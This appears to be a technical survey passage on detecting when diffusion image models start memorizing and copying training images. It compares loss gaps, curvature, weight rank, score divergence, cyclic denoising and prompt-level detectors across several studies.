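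The SSCD scores for SDXL above come from finished LoRAs, so they don't show when memorization began, and other work on newer models provides little evidence about this either. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) describes an SDXL LoRA trained to memorize 51 image-prompt pairs, but compares the model only before and after fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues tested 20 publicly shared LoRAs for FLUX, a more recent family of image generators. They did not have the training images, so they could judge whether a LoRA reproduced a famous character but not whether it copied a particular picture. Saglietti and colleagues followed training on FLUX.2 and found that a person's identity and pose emerged before the exact appearance of the training image, but they show this only with examples for three people.

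None of these studies uses the loss gap or counts of copies at successive checkpoints to locate onset in SDXL or FLUX, and there appears to be no such study of Stable Diffusion 3. The claim that onset in fine-tuning is proportional to n is therefore based on results from Stable Diffusion v2.1 with training sets much larger than most people use.

That rule gives implausible results for very small sets. In the run with 8,192 images, the early-stopping point came after one step per image, or 16 passes through the set. For five photographs of a dog, one step per image would mean stopping after five steps, while 16 passes at one photograph per step would mean stopping after 80. The examples in *T-LoRA* suggest that even 200 steps may be too few to learn a subject, so a model fine-tuned on so few photographs may start to copy parts of them before it has learned the subject.

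## Using the gap between training and validation loss to detect onset

Counting copies at every checkpoint takes a lot of computation. Generating 10,000 images in 50 denoising steps each takes 500,000 runs of the network, or a million with guidance, and can still miss rare copying. Measuring the loss on 1,024 training images and 1,024 held-out images at eight noise levels takes about 16,000 runs. That makes the loss gap a practical warning sign during fine-tuning, but a model can have lower loss on training images than on new ones without copying them.

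Two of the image studies below concern fine-tuning: the long Stable Diffusion run from the previous section and a study of methods that teach a model a single subject. The rest used models trained from scratch.

### How to measure the gap

1. Before training, set aside a random sample of images with their captions. Keep near-duplicates, or photographs from the same session, on the same side of the split. Otherwise the model learns about the held-out images indirectly and the gap stays too small.
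2. Choose several noise levels and draw a noise image for each picture at each level. Save these draws for reuse.
3. At each checkpoint, compute the denoising loss on the held-out images and on an equal number of training images. Switch off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. The loss that a training program prints usually includes the effect of dropout, so it is not comparable.
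4. Subtract the training loss from the validation loss at each noise level. Then subtract the gap measured before fine-tuning began, which reflects only chance differences between the two sets.
5. Take as onset the first step at which the result exceeds a threshold.

Studies vary the details. Favero and colleagues had checkpoints only at intervals, so they interpolated both loss curves on a logarithmic grid of steps and looked for the first point where the gap passed a fixed value. Bonnaire and colleagues measured both losses at a single low noise level, about 0.14 on the scale from 0 to 1, and repeated the measurement with five draws of noise. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, used a relative gap at each noise level:

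G(σ) = (L_val(σ) − L_train(σ)) / L_train(σ)

Here L_val and L_train are the average squared errors of the reconstructed clean image. These errors are far larger at high noise than at low noise, so dividing by L_train puts all noise levels on a comparable scale.

No single threshold suits every model, because the loss depends on the images, the resolution and the weight given to each noise level. A very low threshold also flags harmless gaps, such as those caused by slight overfitting in a network too small to memorize its training set.

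### Three events that are easy to confuse

The gap opening, the validation loss reaching its minimum and the first copies appearing are separate events. These invented figures show how they might unfold in one run:

| Step | Training loss | Validation loss | Gap | Copies among 10,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 0.044 | 0.046 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 8,000 | 0.039 | 0.044 | 0.005 | 0 |
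| 16,000 | 0.033 | 0.046 | 0.013 | 0 |
| 32,000 | 0.025 | 0.052 | 0.027 | 40 |

By step 4,000, there is a gap between training and validation loss. Validation loss is lowest at step 8,000, and copies appear between steps 16,000 and 32,000. Someone who waits for validation loss to rise will notice a problem only at step 16,000.

The gap starts to grow before the validation loss reaches its minimum, as long as the training loss is still falling. At the minimum, the validation loss is momentarily flat, so any further fall in the training loss widens the gap. If the threshold for the gap is set too high, detection can still come after the minimum.

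In the CelebA runs of Bonnaire and colleagues, the training and held-out losses were almost identical at first. Then the training loss kept falling while the held-out loss rose, and copies appeared only after further training. This delay occurred consistently across training set sizes. The researchers explain that a slight fit to the empirical score is enough to separate the losses, but a network must fit it fairly closely before sampling ends on a training image. Favero and colleagues likewise found no copies from their CIFAR-10 model, trained on 16,384 images, at the step where its losses separated.

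Some of the delay comes from how researchers count copies. A larger sample, or a criterion that also caught partial copies, would shorten it.

The delay can also be very long. In the idealized wide network of Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues, the training loss falls nearly to zero long before the model copies anything. A gap is therefore a reason to look for copies, but it does not prove that any exist. The delay is unknown for fine-tuned Stable Diffusion because the researchers checked for copies at only two checkpoints.

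The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss may not generate the best images. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues compared several schedules for when to stop training at each noise level. When they ended sampling before removing all the noise, a schedule with a higher held-out loss sometimes produced a distribution slightly closer to the true one than the schedule with the lowest loss did.

### Why the raw loss is noisy

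The loss printed during fine-tuning often fluctuates too much to show a trend. Each training step uses a few images with random noise and random diffusion times, and the choice of time affects the loss most. Estimating the noise is harder in a nearly clean image than in one that is almost pure static, so a batch with several nearly clean images has a high loss even if the model has not changed.

Voronov, Khoroshikh and colleagues (2023), in *Is This Loss Informative?*, separated these sources of variation. They used Textual Inversion, which teaches Stable Diffusion a subject from a few photographs by training only the vector for one new word. They trained with random inputs as usual, but also evaluated the model on a separate batch with some inputs held fixed. Resampling the captions or the autoencoder's random draws left the trend in the loss visible. Resampling the images or the noise hid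 it unless the batch was large. Resampling the diffusion times made the loss uninformative at every batch size they tried.

The remedy is to evaluate every checkpoint on the same images with the same captions, noise and diffusion times. An image that is hard to denoise at one checkpoint is usually hard at the next, so most of the variation cancels when one subtracts the two losses. If m is the number of images, s is the standard deviation of the loss across images and ρ is the correlation between an image's losses at the two checkpoints, the standard error of the change in average loss is

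SE = s √(2(1 − ρ)/m)

With 1,024 images and a loss standard deviation of 0.1, using independent noise at each checkpoint gives a standard error of 0.1 × √(2/1,024) = 0.0044 for the change in mean loss between two checkpoints, assuming the losses are uncorrelated. If reusing the noise raises the correlation to 0.95, the standard error falls to 0.0010. A real change of 0.003 would then be clearly detectable, whereas with independent noise it would be hard to distinguish from random variation. Getting the same precision with independent noise would take 20 times as many images.

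The change in the loss gap between checkpoints is less certain than the change in one set's loss, because the gap involves two sets of images. With 1,024 images in each set and a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of this change is 0.0014. A threshold of three standard errors would be about 0.004, compared with 0.019 for independent noise. The correlation falls as the model changes, so a comparison with a distant checkpoint is less precise. At a correlation of 0.8, for example, the standard error for one set doubles to 0.0020.

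Reusing noise does not remove chance differences between the two sets of images. One set may contain more pictures with plain backgrounds, which are easier to denoise, creating a gap before fine-tuning begins. The procedure therefore subtracts this initial gap, but the correction is imperfect because fine-tuning may improve the model more on one kind of picture than on another.

### DVAR, an early use of fixed inputs

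Voronov and colleagues turned their finding into a stopping rule called DVAR (Deterministic Variance Evaluation). At the start of training, it draws eight inputs from the user's photographs and fixes their noise and diffusion times. It computes the loss on this batch after every step and stops training when

variance of the last N losses / variance of all losses so far < a

A small ratio means the curve has flattened. The rule used N = 310 and a = 0.15 for Textual Inversion, and N = 440 and a = 0.4 for DreamBooth with LoRA. It was tested on 48 subjects and styles with Stable Diffusion v1.5. It made some methods up to eight times faster with little loss of quality, because most subjects stopped improving long before the standard number of steps.

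DVAR detects when training has converged, not whether the model is copying its training images. It uses no held-out images, so a falling loss could mean that the model is learning what a dog looks like or that it is learning the exact photograph. A flat loss does not rule out copying, because the loss may have flattened after the model memorized its few pictures. With a larger training set, DVAR might stop training after the model learns the shared structure and before it learns individual images, when the training loss changes slowly, but Voronov and colleagues did not test it for that purpose.

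One could apply the same fixed noise to held-out photographs and track the gap between training and validation loss. But with only four or five pictures of a subject, holding one out removes a large share of the training data, and the loss on a single photograph is a poor estimate of the loss on new pictures in general.

### Which noise levels to measure

Kaiser and Kollmann measured the relative gap in image generators that take a class label instead of a caption. They used models trained on CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100, and ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs. The gap grew with longer training, larger models and smaller datasets. It was largest at intermediate noise levels and dropped sharply on either side. With long enough training, the validation error at those levels began to rise while the training error kept falling.

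They explain this pattern with a model of points on a circle, where training and validation points alternate. A perfect fit to the training points would reconstruct each noisy point y as the weighted average x̄(y) of nearby training points. To imitate a real network's imprecision, they blur every training point by an amount δ. The reconstruction then becomes

D(y) = [σ²/(σ² + δ²)] x̄(y) + [δ²/(σ² + δ²)] y

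with the average computed at the slightly higher noise level √(σ² + δ²). If the noisy point came from a clean point x, so that y = x + σε, the error is

D(y) − x = [σ²/(σ² + δ²)] (x̄(y) − x) + [δ²/(σ² + δ²)] σε

The first term creates the gap, because x̄(y) can land on a training point but never on a validation point that lies between two of them. The second term is the same for both sets. The gap is large only at intermediate noise levels. When the noise is much weaker than the blur, the first term nearly vanishes. With δ = 0.5, its coefficient is 0.04 at σ = 0.1, compared with 0.8 at σ = 1. When the noise is very strong, x̄(y) is close to the average of all training points, which is about as far from validation points as from training points.

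*Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) traces memorization during sampling to a medium range of noise levels and recommends directing countermeasures at that range. The boundaries of the range depend on the scale of the pixel values, the resolution and the density of the training set, so it is safer to measure the gap between training and validation loss at several noise levels than to copy a level from another study.

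Captions probably shift the gap toward higher noise levels. Kaiser and Kollmann retrained a model on CIFAR-10 several times, with the images sorted into a different number of classes each time. With more classes, the gap grew and moved toward higher noise, but at the lowest noise levels the number of classes made no difference. A caption that belongs to one image is the extreme case, a class with a single member, so someone fine-tuning a text-to-image model should also measure the gap at high noise levels, where a model without captions would show little gap.

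### Copying while the validation loss falls

Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) report an apparent counterexample in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*. They trained six models from scratch on 64×64-pixel ImageNet images and tracked the loss on 1,024 held-out images. This validation loss fell throughout training for every model, including those that copied heavily. They conclude that validation loss alone cannot detect memorization and propose using the curvature of the loss instead.

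They write that copying reached 100% within about a million steps for every model except the one trained on 4,096 images. Their detailed counts, which use the ratio rule on 10,000 generated pictures, are much lower for the larger training sets:

| Training images | First checkpoint with lasting copying | Highest copy rate in the detailed counts |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,000 | 99.8% |
| 256 | 5,000 | 95.5% |
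| 512 | 7,000 | 85.0% |
| 1,024 | 20,000 | 19.9% |
| 2,048 | 100,000 | 0.57% |
| 4,096 | None | 0.03% |

The first two rates come from the earliest checkpoint above 95%, so copying may have risen further in those models. The counterexample is strong for the smallest sets, where nearly every picture was a copy, but much weaker for the set of 2,048 images, where fewer than 1% of pictures were copies.

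The gap between training and validation loss can widen even while validation loss falls, if training loss falls faster. Sule and colleagues provide some evidence that this happened. They removed the ten most-copied images from the sets of 128 and 1,024, trained new models without them, and compared each image's loss in the model that had trained on it with its loss in the model that had not. Because both losses were measured on the same image, differences in difficulty cannot explain the gap. It opened quickly, leveled off, and widened again late in training. But the most-copied images will show a larger gap than average, so the comparison does not show how early a gap across the whole training set would have become visible.

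Their way of averaging may also have hidden a rise in the validation loss. The models learned to estimate noise, but the researchers converted each estimate into a clean image and measured the error of that image. For a single noisy picture the two errors are related by

‖x̂₀ − x‖² = (σₜ²/αₜ²) ‖ε̂ − ε‖²

where x̂₀ is the reconstructed image and ε̂ the estimated noise. They then averaged over diffusion times drawn evenly from 1 to 999. With the usual linear noise schedule, the factor σₜ²/αₜ² is about 0.12 at time 100, 12 at time 500 and more than 3,000 at time 900. Errors at high noise therefore dominate the average.

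Suppose the model begins to memorize, and the average squared error of its noise estimate on held-out images rises by 0.01 at time 100. The clean-image error at that time rises by only about 0.001. If the noise error at time 900 falls by 0.00001, the clean-image error there falls by about 0.03, thirty times the rise at time 100. The clean-image error averaged over all times can therefore keep falling even though the model is getting worse on new images at the noise levels where memorization shows.

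This explanation fits the other studies. Bonnaire and colleagues measured the held-out loss at one low noise level and saw it rise, and Kaiser and Kollmann saw it rise at intermediate levels. The explanation remains unproven for these ImageNet models, which differ from the others in more than the weighting. Plotting their validation loss separately at each noise level would show whether it is correct.

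### Drift toward the training data before the validation minimum

Even when validation loss does rise, it may rise too late to serve as a warning. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) trained 15 networks on separate sets of 1,024 CelebA faces, using nearly the same setup as Bonnaire and colleagues. They compared the networks' outputs throughout training, as Favero and colleagues had done with two networks. The outputs became more alike at first, then began to diverge well before the held-out loss reached its minimum. Near the minimum, some pictures had features that closely resembled those of a training face but were not copies. The average copy rate under the ratio rule stayed below 0.1% at every checkpoint.

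Divergence alone does not prove that anything is wrong, because two estimates can move apart while both become more accurate. Suppose two people estimate an average whose true value is 1, and both start with a guess of 0. After collecting separate samples, they revise their estimates to 0.8 and 1.1. They now disagree, but both are much closer to the truth. Similarly, a network that learns fine detail from limited data can improve while becoming more dependent on its training set.

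Garnier-Brun and colleagues therefore also checked whether the networks treated training images differently. They gave pairs of networks the same noisy pictures and compared their estimates. Early in training, the networks disagreed by the same amount on pictures from either training set as on pictures from neither. After the outputs began to diverge, the amount of disagreement started to differ between the two kinds of picture, and the difference was clear by the time the held-out loss reached its minimum.

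The researchers ran a stricter test on artificial data. They generated strings of 16 symbols from a grammar with known probabilities, so they could calculate how close new strings should be to the training set by chance. A model trained on 12,000 strings was producing strings closer to its training data than chance would explain before its held-out loss reached its minimum. In another test, they partly noised strings and had the model restore them. At the checkpoint where generated strings were least biased, the model recovered training strings and new strings about equally often. At the minimum of the held-out loss, it recovered training strings more often than new ones, although it had also become better at restoring new ones.

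Garnier-Brun and colleagues attribute the drift to the order in which the model learns. It first learns short-range patterns, for which it has plenty of examples. When it reaches patterns that the training set is too small to determine, it fills them in with details of its training strings. This rough approximation still lowers the held-out loss because it is better than ignoring the patterns. The drift lasted longer with 5,000 training strings and was negligible with 70,000. Drift before the held-out loss reaches its minimum may therefore matter most for small training sets, though they did not test fine-tuning or large image generators.

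They compared the drift with the minimum of the held-out loss, not with the opening of the loss gap. Their analysis suggests that the gap could give an earlier warning. Let μ(y) be the best possible reconstruction of a noisy image y for someone who knew the underlying distribution, and let D(y) be the network's reconstruction. For the squared error used with images, their decomposition of the loss becomes

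‖D − x‖² = ‖x − μ‖² + ‖D − μ‖² − 2(x − μ)·(D − μ)

The first term does not depend on the network, and the second is the distance between the network's answer and the ideal answer, μ(y). The last term averages to zero on new images because μ(y) is the average of the clean images that could have produced y. The average need not be zero on training images. If the network's answer moves from μ(y) toward the training image x, the last term lowers the training loss and contributes to the gap. The network affects the held-out loss only through the second term, which can keep shrinking while the network's answers move further toward its training data.

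In the string models, which used a different loss with the same structure, the corresponding term began to lower the training loss markedly before the held-out loss reached its minimum. A precise measurement of the gap might detect this, but a threshold high enough to ignore random variation might not. No one appears to have tested how early the gap would reveal the drift in a fine-tuned image model.

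There is evidence of a similar drift in larger networks. Kaiser and Kollmann took unfinished images from the sampling process of an ImageNet model and had the model predict the final image. Using DINOv2 features, they compared each prediction with its 20 nearest training images and its 20 nearest validation images of the same class. The predictions were closer to the training images, and the difference grew with longer training and larger models. Similarity to the validation images did not fall, so measuring that alone would not have revealed the drift.

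*Early Detection and Reduction of Memorization for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (Slack and Al Moubayed, 2025) found a similar pattern in fine-tuned language models, where word-for-word memorization often rose sharply well before the models reached their best validation score.

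## Signals of memorization other than the loss

The loss gap requires held-out images and can appear long before copying begins, so researchers have looked for other signs of memorization in a model's generated images, its weights and the shape of its learned score. Most of this work uses small models trained from scratch. Only two of the experiments below involve fine-tuning. One tests the free-energy criterion on two models that take no written prompts. In the other, Wen and colleagues applied a filter while fine-tuning Stable Diffusion. Researchers tested most single-prompt detectors on released versions of Stable Diffusion.

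### Counting copies and measuring image quality

Counting copies is the most direct test, so researchers judge other signals against it. It requires the training set and, for 10,000 pictures, about 500,000 runs of the network per checkpoint.

The measured onset also depends on how many pictures one generates. When Sule and colleagues first found lasting copying in their ImageNet model trained on 2,048 images, only 2 of 10,000 generated pictures were copies. If that was the true rate, a sample of 1,000 pictures would have had an 18% chance of containing a copy.

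The measured onset of memorization also depends on the chosen threshold. In *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry*, Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026) trained a U-Net on 1,024 CelebA faces. They saw the first copies at step 90,000, but the copy rate did not pass 1% until step 155,000.

FID takes as many generated pictures as copy counting and reveals much less. One might hope that a memorizing model would score better against its training images than against held-out ones, but Marion and Wu found almost no difference between the two scores at any point in training, even as their CIFAR-10 models went from new images to copies. The triangle inequality explains why. For generated images G, training images T and held-out images H, any distance D satisfies

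|D(G, T) − D(G, H)| ≤ D(T, H)

FID is a squared distance, so the triangle inequality applies to its square root. The training set T and the held-out set H are random samples from the same collection, so the distance between them is small, and a model's FID scores against the two sets must stay close. A model that returned its training set exactly would score as well against the held-out images as a new set of real photographs of the same size would.

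FID can also rise for reasons unrelated to copying. In a run on 2,048 images, Marion and Wu saw FID fall, rise and fall again, a pattern known as double descent. The sliced Wasserstein distance, another measure of how far generated images are from real ones, followed the same pattern. In the middle phase, the model had a low training loss but generated images far from the real distribution. Both measures rose whether the generated images were compared with the training images or the held-out ones, so ordinary overfitting cannot be the cause.

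Marion and Wu suspected that the model learned to remove large amounts of noise before small ones, but they found no such pattern when they split the loss by noise level. They did not see double descent in similar experiments on ImageNet, and its cause is unknown.

Favero reports a more useful pattern, in which FID falls at first, then rises after the losses separate, as the model starts copying. This can happen when the reference images are more varied than the training set. But a rising FID alone is not enough to distinguish copying from double descent.

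### The curvature of the loss

Sule and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't require generating images. They measure how sharply the loss on an image curves as its pixels change slightly. If a model has learned a separate pull toward each training image, its loss should curve more sharply around those images than around new ones.

The second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels form a matrix, the Hessian, and the curvature of an image is the sum of the squares of all its entries. With C_train and C_val as the average curvatures of the training and held-out images, the signal is the relative difference

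ΔCurv(τ) = |C_train(τ) − C_val(τ)| / |C_train(τ)|

and training would stop when it exceeds a chosen threshold.

In their detailed ImageNet experiments, Sule and colleagues instead estimated the trace of the Hessian H (the sum of its diagonal entries). For each image, they averaged vᵀHv over 32 random draws of diffusion time, noise and a vector v whose entries are +1 or −1. The trace can be small even when the defined curvature, a sum of squares, is large. If the loss curves upward by 3 in one direction and downward by 3 in another, the trace is 0, but the sum of squares is 18.

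Measuring curvature with 32 draws per image on 1,024 training and 1,024 held-out images takes about 65,000 calculations per checkpoint. Each involves second derivatives and takes several times as long as an ordinary run of the network. Curvature therefore probably takes less compute than counting copies among 10,000 pictures, but much more than the loss gap.

The gap between the training and held-out curvatures also gives little or no advance warning of copying. In a model trained on 128 CelebA faces, the two curvatures separated at about the step where copying began to accelerate. With 10,240 faces, they separated much later, at around step 100,000, which was also when copying set in. The training curvature alone does not identify the onset, because it was already rising while the copy rate was flat.

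On ImageNet, the held-out curvature fell to a minimum and rose again once the models were copying heavily. The relative difference peaked around step 100,000, but lasting copying had begun by step 20,000 in every model trained on 1,024 images or fewer. Sule and colleagues acknowledge that the peak marks a period when memorization is already high and that finding the onset would require a better statistic.

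Copied images generally had higher curvature than the rest, but an image's curvature did not predict how often the model copied it, so curvature does not show which images are most at risk either.

### The rank of the weights and other spectral signals

The cheapest signal uses only the model's weights. The singular values of a weight matrix, a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ …, measure how much the matrix stretches its input along each of its main directions, and its stable rank is

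(a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + …) / a₁²

A high stable rank means that the matrix acts strongly in many directions. For example, a matrix with four equal singular values has a stable rank of 4, while one with singular values 2, 1, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.75. Calculating the stable rank doesn't require any images or running the network.

*Spectral Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* compares stable rank with the amount of memorization in 18 training runs on CIFAR-10, covering six training-set sizes. Across runs, the correlation was 0.754. Within a run, which is what matters for deciding when to stop training, it averaged 0.426, so a linear fit would explain only about 18% of the variation. Some of the within-run correlation may arise simply because stable rank and memorization both rise over time. Training loss gave no signal within a run.

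A stopping rule based on stable rank reduced memorization by 27 to 34 percentage points with small training sets and did not stop training unnecessarily with large ones. A 34-point reduction could be a fall from 34% to zero or from 90% to 56%, so the figure does not show that the rule stops training before copying begins.

All 18 runs trained only on CIFAR-10. In fine-tuning, the pretrained weights would dominate each matrix, and small updates might hardly change its stable rank. The stable rank of the change in the weights could work better, but it is a different signal and would need its own test.

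The same study also tracked how the network's internal features diverged. This divergence correlated with memorization across runs at 0.793 when measured at diffusion time 100, but noise obscured the signal at time 500.

*Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues, 2026) examines the singular values of the network's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the noisy image. Jaziri and colleagues trained a U-Net on 4,096 CelebA faces and compared checkpoints. As the copy rate grew, one singular value increasingly stood out from the rest at diffusion times between 200 and 400 out of 1,000. At lower noise, the values became more even again. Jaziri and colleagues do not report whether this pattern appeared before the first copies.

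Two studies propose watching the quality of the network's internal features:

- *Evaluating the Representation Space of Diffusion Models via Self-Supervised Principles* (2026) measures how much of the features consists of variation caused by noise and by random edits to the image. This share, which the study calls the Invariant Contamination Ratio, falls and then rises when training data are scarce, and the U-shape precedes the rise of memorization. The calculation uses only training images, without labels or a second network.
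- *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling* (2025) trains on 4,096 CIFAR images and tests how useful the features are at each noise level. Early in training they are most useful at an intermediate level. Later, when the model begins to memorize, their quality simply declines as noise increases.

### Score divergence and basin volume

Verma and colleagues measure how strongly the learned score points toward individual images from nearby. The divergence of the score at a noisy image y adds up, over all pixels, how fast each component of the score changes with its own pixel. It is strongly negative where the score points strongly inward from every side. Close to an isolated training image xᵢ, the empirical score is about (xᵢ − y)/σ², so its divergence is −d/σ² for an image of d pixels.

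In the earlier example with training points at −1 and +1 and a noise level of 0.1, the divergence at +1 is −100 for the empirical score and −0.99 for the population score. If a model has begun to learn the empirical score, its divergence should therefore be lower around training images than around held-out ones.

Verma and colleagues estimate it by adding a little noise to an image, choosing 64 random points on a small sphere around the result, and averaging how strongly the score points outward there. They mostly report a version that uses only the direction of the score and ranges from −1 to 1. At 64 network runs per image, measuring 1,024 training and 1,024 held-out images takes about 131,000 runs, roughly a quarter of the compute needed to generate 10,000 pictures.

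In the run on 1,024 CelebA faces, events came in this order:

| Event | Training step |
|---|---|
| Held-out loss reaches its minimum | 45,000 |
| Divergence separates training from held-out images | 65,000 |
| First copies appear | 90,000 |
| Copy rate exceeds 1% | 155,000 |

Score divergence gave 25,000 steps of warning before the first copy, but the loss gave more. The held-out loss reached its minimum 20,000 steps before the divergences separated, and the gap between training and held-out loss opens no later than that minimum. For someone who has both training and held-out images, score divergence provides a later warning and takes more compute.

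The main advantage of the divergence is that outsiders can use it when they have a finished model but not its training set. From step 5,000 on, the divergence around generated pictures closely followed the divergence around training images, so outsiders can compare generated pictures, rather than training images, with new photographs of the same kind. The loss gap cannot be measured by substituting generated pictures for training images.

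With 512, 1,024 and 2,048 faces, the divergences separated after about the same number of steps per training image, so the onset of this signal scales with training-set size, as the onset of copying does. The separation appears only at very low noise and fades as noise increases.

Basin volume measures the size of the region from which denoising leads back to a given image. Verma and colleagues add increasing amounts of noise to the image, find the largest amount from which deterministic denoising still recovers it, and use the distance between the noisy and original images as a radius r. The basin volume is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of that radius:

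V = π^(d/2) r^d / Γ(d/2 + 1)

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. For a 32 by 32 pixel grayscale face, d is 1,024, so a radius only 1% larger multiplies the volume by about 27,000. The researchers therefore report its logarithm. During training, the average basin grew around training and generated images and shrank around held-out ones. A real basin need not be a ball, so the volume is only a rough indicator of its size.

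Verma and colleagues got similar results with an artificial mixture of Gaussians and with diffusion transformers trained on CIFAR-10. They did not track the signals through a fine-tuning run, and all their photographs were 32 by 32 pixels.

### Latent memorization

Between steps 65,000 and 90,000 in that run, the learned score already behaved differently around training images than around other images, but ordinary sampling produced no copies. Verma and colleagues call this state latent memorization. A small basin around a training image has little effect on ordinary sampling if paths that start from pure noise almost never enter it.

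The researchers use cyclic denoising to test whether such basins exist. It adds a limited amount of noise to a picture, removes it with the model, and repeats the process with fresh noise. The picture drifts among similar pictures until it reaches a region it rarely leaves. The researchers then compare the result with the training set.

A model trained on 4,096 CelebA faces had a copy rate of 0.1% at step 20,000 under ordinary sampling, and more than 30% after 500 rounds of cyclic denoising. Cyclic denoising also recovered some training images from an earlier checkpoint of this model and from a checkpoint of a CIFAR-10 model trained on 8,192 images, although ordinary sampling produced no copies at either checkpoint. Only some of the training images had basins of attraction that drew samples toward them under cyclic denoising.

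For a model with the exact empirical score, Verma and colleagues prove that a picture that has reached a training image tends to stay there. The probability of returning to xᵢ after one round at noise level σ is at least

1 − ½ Σⱼ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/8σ²)

where the sum runs over all the other training images. If 1,000 other images all lie at a distance of 8σ, the bound is 83%, and at 10σ it is 99.8%. Isolated images therefore hold a picture more firmly, and adding more noise makes escape easier. In the CelebA experiment, pictures did not settle at all when the noise was too strong. The proof does not explain how a picture first gets near a training image, and it assumes a model that has fully memorized its data, which these checkpoints had not.

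Settling down alone does not show memorization. At an early CIFAR-10 checkpoint, 51% of the pictures settled on images that matched no single training image, such as stripes or nearly uniform colors. That share fell to 16% at a later checkpoint and to 1% by step 200,000. Distinguishing these images from memorized ones requires the training set.

Because of latent memorization, a copy count of zero is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, especially for private data such as medical scans. The diagnostic is too slow for routine monitoring because it takes tens to hundreds of rounds of denoising per picture. Verma and colleagues also found latent memorization in the released Stable Diffusion v1.4, where the first picture for a prompt sometimes looked nothing like the training image that later emerged. Whether latent memorization develops on a similar schedule during fine-tuning is unknown.

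### The free-energy criterion

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Thermodynamic Singularity*, base their signal on the size of the score at the end of sampling. With N pictures in the process of generation, they calculate

Φ = −(β/2)(1/N) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ + s(xᵢ)‖²

where xᵢ is the i-th partly denoised picture, s is the learned score and β sets how much noise each step involves. The name comes from thermodynamics. If the pictures were diffusing particles, Φ would be proportional to the rate at which their free energy falls.

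For a model that has memorized its training images, Φ tends to minus infinity as the noise level σ goes to zero. A noisy image being denoised toward a training image is about σ√d away from it, so the empirical score there has length about √d/σ, which grows without limit as σ falls. In the two-point example with σ = 0.1, the mean squared value of the empirical score is 100, while that of the population score is just under 1.

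Kim and colleagues argue that a model whose score stays small cannot be copying, but that a large score does not prove copying. The disk pictures described earlier vary in only five ways, so even a perfect model must push noise out of every other direction, and its score also grows as σ falls. For disk pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, the average squared score would be about 1,019/σ² for the perfect model and 1,024/σ² for one that copies. Photographs are less constrained than disks, but most random changes to their pixels still produce something that isn't a photograph.

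The criterion needs no training or held-out images. It uses noise estimates that the sampler already makes, so it adds almost no computation to image generation.

Kim and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 model and a latent diffusion model of CelebA-HQ, a collection of high-resolution celebrity portraits, on subsets of different sizes. They generated 1,024 pictures from each fine-tuned model and counted copies with LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, using a stricter cutoff for CIFAR-10:

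| Fine-tuning images | Copy rate, CIFAR-10 | Copy rate, CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.8% | 57.7% |
| 200 | 94.5% | 8.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.7% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 0.8% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% |
| 20,000 | 0.4% | 0% |

In another version, they alternated between training on a fixed set of 100 images and making a single pass through 5,000 images from the full collection. With 10 passes through the small set each time, under 1% of the images the CIFAR-10 model generated were copies; with 100 passes, 33% were. In both versions, the value of Φ near zero noise was consistent with the amount of copying.

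A further experiment suggests that copying depends on large scores. When Kim and colleagues penalized them while fine-tuning the CelebA-HQ model, the copy rate fell from 28.5% to 0.05% and FID improved. Under a looser cutoff, 15% of the pictures still resembled a training image, compared with 33% without the penalty.

These experiments come closer to fine-tuning than most work on other signals, but they do not show when memorization begins. Kim and colleagues compare models fine-tuned under different conditions, not successive checkpoints of one run, so it is unclear whether Φ changes before a model produces its first copies. The fine-tuning images also came from data the models had already been trained on, so neither model had to learn a new kind of picture.

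### Judging one prompt or one picture

A company that runs an image generator may want to know whether a particular prompt will produce a copy. Wen and colleagues answer this with the two noise estimates that guidance already requires. They average the size of the difference over the T sampling steps:

d = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ε̂(xₜ, prompt) − ε̂(xₜ, empty)‖

Here d is the detection score, not the number of pixels. The difference is unusually large for a memorized prompt because the prompt pulls every starting noise toward the same image, as the empirical score for a unique caption would.

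Wen and colleagues tested the score on 500 prompts that Stable Diffusion v1 had memorized and 2,000 that they assumed it had not. They set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of those 2,000. With one image per prompt, the score detected 76% of the memorized prompts after the first sampling step, which took 0.2 seconds, and 94% after ten steps. An older method, which generates 16 images per prompt and checks whether they resemble one another, detected 52% and took about 40 seconds. Neither method needs the training images.

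Asthana and Belagiannis (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*, refine this idea by using the direction of the difference as well as its size. At low noise, the learned distribution curves much more sharply in some directions than in others, and for memorized prompts the difference lines up with the score for the empty prompt. Their detector adds this alignment to the size measured at high noise. It runs on pure noise without any denoising and is about five times as fast as the best earlier method.

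Asthana and Belagiannis also find that size alone separates prompts poorly at low noise, whereas Kim and colleagues found that it worked better at the last sampling step than at the first. They probably disagree because Asthana and Belagiannis gave the network pure noise even when they set the diffusion time for a nearly clean image, while Kim and colleagues used images that were nearly clean.

Verma and colleagues compared prompts by the difference between the score divergence with the prompt and without it. After 60 rounds of cyclic denoising, this difference identified 87% of memorized prompts, compared with 84% for Wen and colleagues' measure on the same prompts and at the same false-alarm rate. Wen and colleagues' simpler measure still ranked the prompts better overall and took far less computation.

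Other detectors need no prompt. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) adds a little noise to a finished image, passes it through the network with an empty prompt, and measures how unevenly the internal activations are spread. It applies this method to Stable Diffusion v1.4 and to models of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

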